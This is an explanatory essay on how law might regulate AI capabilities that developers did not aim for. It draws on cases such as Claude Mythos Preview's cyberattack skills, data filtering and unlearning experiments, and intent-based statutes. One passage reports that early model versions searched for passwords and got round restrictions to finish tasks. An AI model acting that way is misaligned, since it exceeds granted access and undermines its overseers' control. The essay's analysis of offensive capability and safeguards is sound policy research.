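# Regulating emergent AI capabilities that nobody set out to build

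## What an unintended capability is, and what a rule can attach to

An unintended capability is something an AI model can do that its developer did not aim for in training, even if someone could have foreseen it. Most such capabilities are harmless, and many are useful. A few are dangerous, and these are hard to fit into law because much of the law on dangerous things depends on what somebody meant to make or do. The difficulty is greatest with general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, because they can perform a much wider range of tasks than a model built only to play Go.

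### How training produces abilities

A programmer who writes payroll software decides what it will do, function by function. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how general-purpose models learn from examples instead of hand-written instructions. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound to a network of adjustable numbers, called weights. The network makes a guess, typically about the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its guesses. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For mathematics and code, a program can assign the rewards by checking whether the answer is right. Developers alternate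 post-training with tests until they are satisfied with the results.

A developer chooses the data and the rewards rather than the individual abilities, and training settles on whatever internal patterns improve the score. Nobody knows how to set the weights by hand so that a model can repair a flaw in a program but cannot exploit one. The score also only roughly matches what the developer wants. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a company may train a model to predict the next word when its real goal is a helpful and accurate product. A pattern that earns reward on one task may also work on tasks the developer never considered. Developers can remove dangerous material from the data, with mixed results, but that too is a choice about data, and only testing shows how it changed the model's abilities.

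### Capability, tendency and use

A capability is something a model can do when someone competently tries to get it to, even if it doesn't ordinarily do it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, say roughly that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The quotation marks are there because they don't assume that models are agents. This definition matters for law in two ways. A failed test may show only that the tester asked badly, so serious testing involves elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and further training to bring out a model's full ability. And because Harding and Sharadin count content filters as part of a model's surroundings, a chatbot that blocks every request for hacking help may still run on a model that can hack.

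*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a tendency, or propensity, as what a system "tends" to do. A system can easily have a capability without the matching tendency, or the reverse. One model may be able to break into networks but never do it unasked, while another often tries and fails. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that a risk requires both. They also found that more of a capability helps with a task, or at least does no harm, whereas a tendency such as caution can spoil the result if it is too strong or too weak. In their tests on six families of language models, capability and tendency together predicted performance better than either did alone.

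Use is what people do with a model, and it can include things the model cannot do by itself. Harding and Sharadin give the example of inexperienced programmers who can make malicious software with help from a model that could not make it alone. Ordinary laws against computer crime attach to use. A rule about unintended capabilities has to attach to something earlier if it is to apply before a crime occurs.

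### Three meanings of "emergent"

People often call such abilities "emergent", but the word has no agreed definition, as Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) found in their survey of the research, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. The most common definition, from Jason Wei and colleagues in 2022, is an ability that is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predictable by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Other writers use the word for anything a model picks up implicitly while learning to predict the next word. Some use it only when someone can point to a new and simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour.

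Lawmakers can leave most of that dispute to the researchers, but they do need to separate three things that policy writing tends to run together:

- *Not aimed at.* The developer did not train for the ability. This is the sense of "unintended".
- *Not predicted.* Nobody expected the ability at that point. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, a think-tank briefing, cites models that began to answer questions in Farsi after their developers scaled them up.
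- *Not discovered until after release.* The ability was there, but the developer's tests missed it. The same briefing recalls how ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, and how some of them found strange responses to particular words that its engineers had not known about. Those were quirks more than skills, but skills can stay hidden in the same way.

A capability can be unintended, unpredicted or undiscovered before release, and any of these can be true without the others. A developer that trains for better translation may get far more of it than it forecast. It may never aim at hacking skill but still expect it, because its last model had some. It may learn of an unexpected ability from its own tests and release the model anyway. These differences also matter legally. What the developer aimed at settles whether it acted with intent, what it could predict bears on whether it was careless,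 and the date of discovery determines whether anyone could have acted before release.

### A coding model that can break into networks

Suppose a company trains a model to write software, using public code and programming exercises and rewarding programs that work. Nobody at the company wants a hacking tool. Before release, a test team instructs the trained model to break into a replica of a company network defended by staff and software, and it succeeds. No outsider has used the model, and nobody has been harmed.

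The case is invented, but it is close to a real one. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had not trained it on security tasks, and its skill at them grew out of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test on a simulated corporate network. Capturing the network takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The testers had told it to attack and had given it access to the network, so the result is evidence of capability but not much evidence of whether the model would attack unprompted. Because the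 network had no active defenders, the institute would not say whether the model could beat a well-defended one.

Later evidence has moved closer to the invented case. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, among other routes, it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Before releasing a model named Astra, the company reported that early test results were too strong for it to rule out that level. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the AI Security Institute has come to see hacking ability as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. A company that trains a strong coding model today can truthfully say it did not aim for hacking ability, but it would have a harder time saying the result was a surprise.

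### The parts of a rule

Any legal rule for this company must specify whom it binds, what triggers it, when it applies, and what consequences follow. The trigger is the fact that makes a duty or prohibition apply.

The European Union's rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) show that one regime can have several triggers, including an amount of computing and an actual security breach. The AI Act, which is in force, binds the providers of general-purpose models, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Its heavier duties generally begin when a provider has used more than 10^25 operations of computing in training, a figure known as a compute threshold. Those providers must then test their models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary companion, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets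 out the details of timing. Companies that sign it commit to carrying out a full risk assessment before major steps such as a release, and to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

Changing any one part of a rule, such as whom it binds, gives a different rule. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, disputes the common view that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It argues that many industries already face rules at several stages of a product's life, and that developers, unlike users, can change the training data or teach the model to refuse. That seems right for the coding model. A rule that bound only users would do nothing until someone broke into a real network, and that person would probably be a criminal already willing to ignore the law.

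The consequence a rule imposes matters as much as what triggers it. Lawmakers can easily require a company that did nothing wrong to file a report, but prison is hard to impose without fault, so criminal law usually requires proof of the accused person's state of mind.

### The ladder of mental states

The clearest account of those states of mind is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes. It is not law, but many state legislatures have adopted it in whole or in part, as Open Casebook's *The Model Penal Code's Answer* explains, and New Jersey's criminal code contains nearly the same definitions. The Code replaced vague old words such as "maliciously" with four defined terms, and it separately covers liability that requires none of them. The differences can be illustrated by a farmer who burns off the stubble in his field in a fire that also burns down a neighbour's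 barn.

- *Purpose.* He lit the fire in order to destroy the barn. Under the Code, the result must be his "conscious object", and "intentionally" means the same thing.
- *Knowledge.* He only wanted a clear field, but the stubble ran up to the barn wall and he was aware that the barn was practically certain to catch.
- *Recklessness.* He noticed the wind blowing towards the barn, saw the danger and lit the stubble anyway. The Code's test is that he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would act.
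- *Negligence.* He never thought about the wind. He should have, and a reasonable person in his place would have.
- *Strict liability.* He checked the forecast, cut a firebreak and kept water at hand, and a freak gust carried the fire across. He answers for the barn all the same.

The Code calls the last of these absolute liability and reserves it for minor offences and for other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it. Civil law, where the consequence is paying for damage, allows it more widely. If a criminal statute specifies no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness by default, so negligence is not enough. Some laws extend recklessness to risks that a person should have considered, which brings it close to negligence, so the definition in each statute needs checking.

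Under the Code, prosecutors must prove the required mental state for each element of an offence separately, and an existing fact is a different element from a result. Once the test team reports, the company knows that its coding model can break into a defended network, but it does not necessarily know that releasing the model will result in a break-in. If it releases the model without safeguards, a prosecutor could argue recklessness, and the defence would reply that the risk was justified because the same model helps programmers find and repair flaws. A company that never ran the test would know less and so might be found to have a less culpable mental state. This is a problem for a safety law, because it could reward companies for not testing.

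### The "unexpected capabilities" argument

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the problem its name in policy debate, the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". Its two dozen authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They observed that models' overall error rates fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but that particular skills, such as unscrambling words, had improved quite suddenly. They also noted that a model might turn out to be good at too many tasks to test them all. New capabilities can also appear after release, because customers train a model further, connect it to new tools and find better prompts. Users had discovered, for instance, that models solved more problems when told to reason step by step.

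From this they concluded that regulation had to begin during development and continue after release, because a law aimed at identifiable users in sensitive sectors would miss abilities that anyone might find and use. They also wanted regulation to cover models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, since precautions must start before anybody knows whether a model has them. As a rough first marker they suggested very large training runs, of around 10^26 operations, but they conceded that their definition was not yet precise enough for regulation.

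The sudden jumps are the weakest part of the argument, because researchers still dispute how much they are an artefact of how tests are scored. But the argument doesn't depend on them, since an ability that grows smoothly can still be one that nobody aimed at or tested for. The 2023 paper said that released models did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety. The results for Mythos Preview came less than three years later.

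They left out one group of models, narrow systems built to do something dangerous, such as designing toxic compounds. They thought that existing law should already cover these systems and that the developer's state of mind makes liability much easier to establish. The company with the coding model has no such state of mind to prove. It has a test report, a model still on its own servers and no victims. Each kind of rule differs in which of those facts, if any, makes it apply, and in whether it applies while the people it binds can still prevent a break-in.

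## How far developers can foresee or prevent a capability

A company that trains a model to write software also gives it some hacking ability, because the two skills overlap. To repair a flaw, a programmer reads the code, notices a case that its writer forgot, works out what input would reach that case, runs the program to confirm it and then corrects the code. An attacker does the same until the last step, which is to write an input that exploits the flaw.

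### How one skill brings another

Finding security flaws takes much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver can report which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch fell within the expected range, but not the start. This was harmless in normal traffic, but an attacker could report a start so far out of range that the computer's arithmetic overflowed. The program then treated the number as both below one limit and above a higher one, tried to write to a memory location that did not exist, and crashed the machine. To spot this, a reader needs to know how computers store numbers,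 how the protocol works and how to follow a value through several steps of code, all of which a good programmer learns for ordinary work.

Training spreads abilities in this way because a model uses one set of weights for every task. An adjustment that helps it track a value through a long program may also help it track an argument through a long contract. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) compared models pre-trained on text alone with models pre-trained on text mixed with code. The models that had seen code did up to 8.2% better, in relative terms, at reasoning in ordinary language. Repairing software and breaking into it are much more alike than code and prose, so more skill is likely to carry over between them.

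Post-training teaches models general working methods. For example, a model rewarded for writing programs that pass their tests gets better at trying an idea, reading the error message and trying again, which is much the same method an intruder uses on a network.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Carlini and his co-authors at Anthropic describe Mythos Preview's hacking skill in the fullest account of a dangerous ability that a developer did not set out to build. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", they wrote, adding that the general improvements behind them also made the model better at patching flaws.

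The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model in a single paragraph to find a security vulnerability, and left it to work. They ran many copies at once and pointed each at a different file so that the copies wouldn't keep finding the same bug. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model in the evening for a way to run code on somebody else's machine, and had a complete, working attack by morning.

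The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, is most relevant to foresight. A month earlier, the company had correctly written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In several hundred attempts to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment, and it gained partial control in 29 more attempts. They also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source software and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

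Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes several limits to these results. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines malicious code, and other defences. Almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, although Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models after the testers removed those bugs. In outside tests, the model failed to get through a simulated network of industrial equipment or find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

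Epoch AI, a research group, examined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks for signs of an advance and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development, the step from knowing about a flaw to using it. Anthropic's testers worried most about that step. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model could turn separate flaws into building blocks and combine them into a complete attack.

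The statement about training rests on the company's word, and "explicitly" does not rule out incidental training. Any large collection of public code contains security fixes, and many web articles explain them, so a model can absorb a good deal of security material without anyone choosing it for that purpose. Anthropic routinely tested its models for hacking ability, and early signs during training suggested that this one would have very strong general capabilities. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. In a few dozen later incidents, mostly with early versions, the model took actions such as searching for passwords or getting round restrictions to finish a task. Anthropic wrote afterwards that it had not known the level of risk when it first let staff use these versions.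 The company had expected a strong model with some hacking skill, but it misjudged how much skill the model would have and what that would lead to.

### Protein design by a general model

A second case of overlap comes from science. Biologists often design new proteins with specialised models such as RFdiffusion, which generates protein shapes. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design both a protein's shape and the sequence of its building blocks by reasoning and writing code.

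凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the laboratory figures. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the sequences and picked which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, with at least one success for each target. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19%, but the comparison is rough because the experiments were separate. In the second experiment, the model rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new sequences still attached. On a computer-run benchmark, 43.7% of the designs from an unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for the specialised model RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2.

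OpenAI's explanation of the ability's origin resembles Anthropic's. らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that the models' reasoning and code suggest they draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. If that is right, no single set of training data on protein design accounts for the skill.

This is strong evidence that general models can reach specialised abilities, but weaker evidence that this ability was unintended. By "intrinsic" OpenAI means that the models produced the designs without specialised biology software, and it could still have hoped for that result. It had earlier trained GPT-4b micro on proteins for work with the company Retro Biosciences, so it plainly wanted its technology to be good at this. Outsiders could also see that models were improving in this area. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on a model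 that went to selected organisations in June 2026, found that it already excelled at carrying out protein-design workflows. Five months later, a related model could produce the designs itself.

### Sudden jumps and the scoring of tests

Developers could see a dangerous ability coming if abilities improved steadily with model size, but for a while, research suggested that many did not. Jason Wei and colleagues, who wrote the most common definition of emergence, collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). On a set of simple arithmetic problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion. For Google's LaMDA, the rise came at 68 billion. A developer who looked only at the smaller versions would have had no reason to expect either result.

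Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities showed up under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer. When the researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give partial credit for almost correct numbers, the curve became smooth. They also made image models appear to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

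Simple arithmetic can reproduce the effect. Language models write in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a word or part of one. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, a test marks it right only if every token is right, and the model's chance of getting each token right does not depend on the others. The chance of a correct answer is then the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

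| Accuracy on each token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the model's per-token accuracy rises by 19 percentage points, which might happen gradually over several model generations. Its test score rises from about one correct answer in nine to nine in ten, so someone who had only the test scores would report a breakthrough.

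Wei and colleagues had themselves noted that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress, so the disagreement was partly about how much this explained. It does not explain everything, because Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found tasks on which models did no better than guessing, even under smoother scoring, until their general error in predicting text fell below a certain point.

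For the coding model, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to a victim, because an intruder who gets nine-tenths of the way into a network usually hasn't stolen anything. The simulated company network that Mythos Preview captured takes 32 steps. If a model had one try at each step, it would complete all of them about 3% of the time with 90% reliability per step, 19% with 95% reliability, and 72% with 99% reliability. Real attackers can retry failed steps, so these figures only illustrate how sharply success can rise with reliability. They suggest that developers should log the number of steps completed, which may give some warning. If they log only completed break-ins, they will see none for a long time and then many.

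### Forecasting a single skill

Recording the right measurements helps developers foresee a capability only if they can project those measurements forward, and research since 2025 is mixed on whether they can. Scores on individual tasks are much less predictable than a model's overall error rate. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho found that the simplest kind of trend closely fit performance on particular tasks only 39% of the time. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

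Chance also affects whether a model acquires a capability. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models repeatedly, changing only the random numbers that each run started from. On some tasks the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that had not. Larger models were more likely to learn it. If large commercial models behave in this way, a developer could at best give a probability that its next model will have a certain skill. It could not resolve the uncertainty by repeating the run, because training at that scale costs too much to do several times.

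Some forecasts have been fairly accurate. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale and colleagues projected models' general ability forward in time, then used it to estimate scores on specific tests. In February 2025 they predicted that by the start of 2026 the best systems would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming repairs. The best scores that companies had reported by then were about 81%. That is a good forecast for planning purposes, but conditions were favourable because the forecasters had many models to learn from and scores were already well above zero and below 100%.

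Developers had no such trend to extrapolate for exploit development in early 2026. Opus 4.6 had succeeded at it close to 0% of the time, so extrapolating from past results would have predicted another score near zero. Even the five-step crash scale gave little warning. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, had performed about equally on it, with one crash each at the third step, so the scale showed no clear lead for the larger model.

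One way round this is to train today's model directly on the worrying skill. Snell and colleagues tested this approach on ordinary tasks in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). Specialised training brought out skills in smaller models than would otherwise show them, and the researchers could sometimes use this pattern to predict how a model with up to four times as much training computation would perform without specialised training. The coding company would have to deliberately build a small hacking model to find out whether its next general model will hack, which is a problem if the law punishes the intention to build one.

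The overall pace of improvement can also change. Anthropic combines each model's scores on hundreds of benchmarks into one number and tracks how quickly that number rises for its best models. With Mythos Preview, the slope of this trend increased to between 1.86 and 4.3 times its earlier value, depending on when the analysts assumed the change began. The range is wide partly because few existing tests were hard enough to measure the model precisely. Anthropic attributed the gain to particular discoveries by its human researchers, which a trend line does not account for, and did not know whether the faster pace would last.

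Even within cybersecurity, the size of the jump depended on the skill. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description, the score rose moderately, from 0.67 for Opus 4.6 to 0.83 for Mythos Preview. Between the same two models, the number of successful Firefox attacks rose from two to 181. A developer could have forecast the CyberGym score reasonably well without foreseeing the increase in Firefox attacks.

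A benchmark score may also be a poor guide to what a model can do outside the test. While developing GPT-4b micro, OpenAI found that scores on protein benchmarks improved predictably with model size, which let it experiment cheaply at small scale. It added that these computer-run tests often have limited value because it is unclear whether a better score makes a model more useful in a laboratory.

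### Filtering the training data

A developer that cannot forecast an ability might still try to prevent it, most directly by leaving the material that would teach it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public experiment with this approach. The researchers trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and removed documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons from the training data for others.

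Their filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms from a list that another language model had written, and kept the documents that contained fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total. In the second stage, a small classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, could review the remaining documents and keep the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for the final phase. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

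O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They had to fix the test first, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on four-option questions. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version that hid the answer options, and they showed no measurable loss in general knowledge or common sense. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by training them for another 10,000 steps on some 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that were trained normally and then given the best existing safeguards.

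Their method failed when the filtered models were given a passage containing the answer, because they could read it and answer correctly. An AI model that can search the web will often have such a passage. The researchers point out that a person could do the same search, so the model may add little. That argument is reasonable for a single fact, but weaker for a model that can gather fifty papers and combine them. The models were also small and weak by commercial standards, and a multiple-choice biology test is very different from laboratory work.

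*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar experiment that Anthropic ran on its own models. Its researchers used classifiers to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pre-trained models from scratch. On a test of harmful knowledge, filtering reduced the model's margin over random guessing by 33%, without a significant loss on the company's tests of useful abilities. How much a filter removes evidently depends heavily on how strict it is, and O'Brien and colleagues had deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. They also note that several large developers mention filtering, but none has given precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result.

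The closest thing to a test on the coding model comes from Moonshot, a Chinese AI company. The Next Web (October 2026) reported in "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the new model's 57.5-point gain.

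### Whether a skill is harder to remove than a fact

Filtering training data reduced a model's performance on weapons biology to chance in one experiment but barely changed hacking ability in another. These results suggest that developers may be able to filter out knowledge but not skill. A precise fact, such as which mutations changed how a virus spreads, appears in few documents, and a model that never sees them has little else from which to work it out. Skill at finding software flaws comes from code in general, which a coding model needs in its training data.

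Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in OpenBSD and elsewhere, so no document in its training data could have described them. Deleting every published report of a security flaw from that data might have left the model with fewer examples to learn from, but it could not have removed information about these flaws.

The two experiments nonetheless make a poor comparison. O'Brien and colleagues used a small model, an aggressive filter and a quiz, while Moonshot used a very large model and a test of hacking, and it is unclear how thorough its filter was. A stricter filter might have lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by more than 9.5 points. Anthropic's weapons filter also targeted knowledge, but left most of it in place. O'Brien and colleagues also distinguished facts from tendencies, such as producing abusive text, and did not test skills. They suggested that filtering seemed to work for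 scientific knowledge but not for tendencies because a tendency, unlike a fact, needs no precise information. Settling the matter would require training one model several times, filtering out the facts of a subject in one run and the practice material in another, and giving every version the same practical tasks.

The claim is probably right for hacking, but it should not be quantified. Some abilities in biology may be as hard to filter out as hacking. If GPT-6 designs proteins by drawing on mathematics, physics and chemistry, as OpenAI suggests, removing papers on protein design may have as little effect as removing hacking manuals did. Some lawmakers want to make filtering a legal duty. Its effect would depend on which of a model's abilities rely on rare documents.

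Even if a developer keeps certain facts out of a model, anyone can supply them in a prompt. As the open-book test showed, a model that hasn't learned a paper's contents can read the paper in a second. Practical skill is harder to supply this way, so if a developer did manage to keep it out, the model would probably lack it for longer.

### Removing an ability after training

Most developers rely less on leaving dangerous material out of training than on changing the model afterwards. They commonly reward the model for refusing dangerous requests. This makes it less likely to use the capability but does not remove it, so a clever enough prompt can still bring it out. A more ambitious family of methods, called unlearning, tries to disrupt the model's internal processing of a subject so that it cannot answer questions about it even when it does not refuse.

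So far the effects of unlearning have mostly been shallow. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo existing methods in models whose weights anyone can download. One leading method quickly stopped working when the researchers trained their protected models on ordinary encyclopaedia text that had nothing to do with weapons. A business that adapts a downloaded model to its own paperwork could therefore remove a safeguard without knowing it.

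The likely explanation is that later training hides an ability but leaves most of it intact. Researchers have had more success when they train a new model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues first suppressed an ability in one model, then trained a fresh model to imitate it. The new model learned the behaviour without inheriting the hidden ability, and retraining was less able to restore it. This method takes far more computation than a quick adjustment, and O'Brien and colleagues note that the models tested had at most 500 million weights.

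Combining methods gives some extra protection. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the main weakness of filtering was that the model could still use a relevant passage supplied in its prompt. Disrupting the model's processing as well left it unable to make good use of the passage. An attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage still defeated every defence. How long an ability stays removed therefore depends on who holds the weights and what resources they are willing to use, and the developer of a downloadable model controls neither.

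A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can instead control who uses the model and which requests it answers. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to a set of partners who maintain important software, and ran monitors that sorted requests into three groups: those with almost no innocent purpose, such as building a computer worm; those with some innocent uses but a high risk; and those that are usually legitimate. It blocked none of these vetted partners' requests, because defenders need the dangerous abilities too. It planned to block the first group, and in many or most cases the second, in any comparable model it released generally. Such controls can stop people from using a model to break into computer systems, even though the model keeps the ability.

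### What a developer can fairly be said to foresee

Foresight has to be judged separately for the kind of ability, for its degree and for its timing.

The company in the running case could foresee the kind of capability that would emerge before it bought any chips. It was deliberately training the component skills of hacking, and earlier models had shown that these skills lead to hacking ability. The AI Security Institute has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, but their abilities were already measurable and improving.

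Developers are much less able to foresee what kind of ability will emerge when nobody has yet named it. They can know only that there will probably be some surprises. CFG compares testers to children on an Easter egg hunt who have not been told how many eggs there are, and quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that some abilities are discovered only after a million people have used a model.

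How strong an ability will become is harder to foresee, even when the ability is familiar. If current models score near the middle of a good test's range, a competent team can predict the next model's score to within perhaps ten points. If they score close to zero, the team can predict little more than that the score will rise. Anthropic had extensive information about Opus 4.6 and described the model accurately, but that description was out of date within a month. Regulators could fairly blame a developer for taking two successes in several hundred attempts as proof that the next model would be safe, but not for failing to predict 181 Firefox attacks.

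A developer knows least in advance about timing, meaning which model will cross a given line and at what point in its training. But it decides how often to test, and more frequent tests can reveal a new capability sooner. Anthropic takes snapshots of its models at various points during training, and early signs from such snapshots led to the 24-hour review. If the coding company tests only the finished model, it may find out about the break-in ability weeks after a snapshot would have revealed it, and after its own staff have begun to use the model on the company's network.

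## Rules that depend on what the developer intended

The company in the running case could have foreseen that its coding model would have some hacking ability, but it didn't want the model to have it. An intent-based rule applies only if the developer aimed at the prohibited result, so what the company could have foreseen matters little, and the outcome depends on what its staff were trying to do.

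### What a prosecutor must prove, and about whom

A statute that depends on intent has to specify which intention it prohibits. In 2023 a seller on a hacking forum offered WormGPT, a chatbot built on a freely available model and advertised for writing malicious software and fraudulent emails. He wanted the tool to have harmful abilities and customers to commit crimes with it. A safety researcher might also train a small model to hack, to forecast whether the next general model will be able to. The researcher wants the model to have the ability but doesn't want anyone to commit a crime with it. The table compares the seller and the researcher with the coding company.

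| What the rule requires | Coding company | Seller of a criminal tool | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the hacking ability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aimed at criminal use | No | Yes | No |
| Knew of the ability | Yes, once the test team reports | Yes | Yes |

A ban on trying to build the ability would stop the researcher's forecasting work, but a ban on building it for crime would not. Neither ban applies to the coding company. Only the rule in the last row does, and it depends on what the developer knew rather than what it intended.

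Courts cannot observe intentions directly, so they infer them from what people did and wrote. For an AI developer, the evidence would include the data it bought, the tasks it rewarded in training, the scores it set as targets, its internal messages and its advertising. Engineers plainly aimed at hacking ability if they rewarded the model for taking over simulated networks, but probably not if they rewarded it for writing programs that pass their tests. Many cases would fall in between, because a company may train a model on hacking exercises to sell a better tool for defenders.

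A company has no mind of its own, so courts have to judge its intent by what its people knew and intended. English courts traditionally looked for a person senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind". In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971) a shop manager failed to notice that staff were selling washing powder above the advertised price, and the House of Lords held that his fault was not Tesco's. In 2023 Parliament extended the rule to cover senior managers for economic crimes. American federal courts go further and can hold a company responsible for what any employee does within the job and partly for the company's benefit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) an appeal court let a jury add together what different employees knew.

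A company's knowledge can be the sum of what its employees know, but their separate aims don't add up to an intention that none of them had. Suppose one engineer includes security exercises because they are cheap and well written, another rewards persistence because customers complain that the model gives up, and a director approves the budget. Together they have produced a model that can break into networks, though each had an innocent purpose and none intended to build one.

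### The Texas act

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* is the main intent-based AI statute in force. Its prohibitions, which are in the state's *Business and Commerce Code*, took effect on 1 January 2026. One section prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person to" harm themselves, harm someone else or engage in crime. A second prohibits systems built or deployed "with the sole intent" of impairing constitutional rights, and a third uses the same phrase for systems that produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes. The word "sole" makes violations of these last two sections very hard to prove, because a developer who can point to one genuine lawful aim has a defense.

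The Texas act's section on discrimination comes closest to the problem of unintended abilities. A company might train a model to rank job applicants by learning from its past hiring, and the model might learn to mark down gaps in employment, which are more common among women, even though nobody chose that result. Lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on one group. The act prohibits only systems developed or deployed "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and it adds that a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself to demonstrate" that intent. Because of the words "by itself", statistics could still support a case alongside other evidence, such as a message from a manager who knew about the disparity and approved of it.

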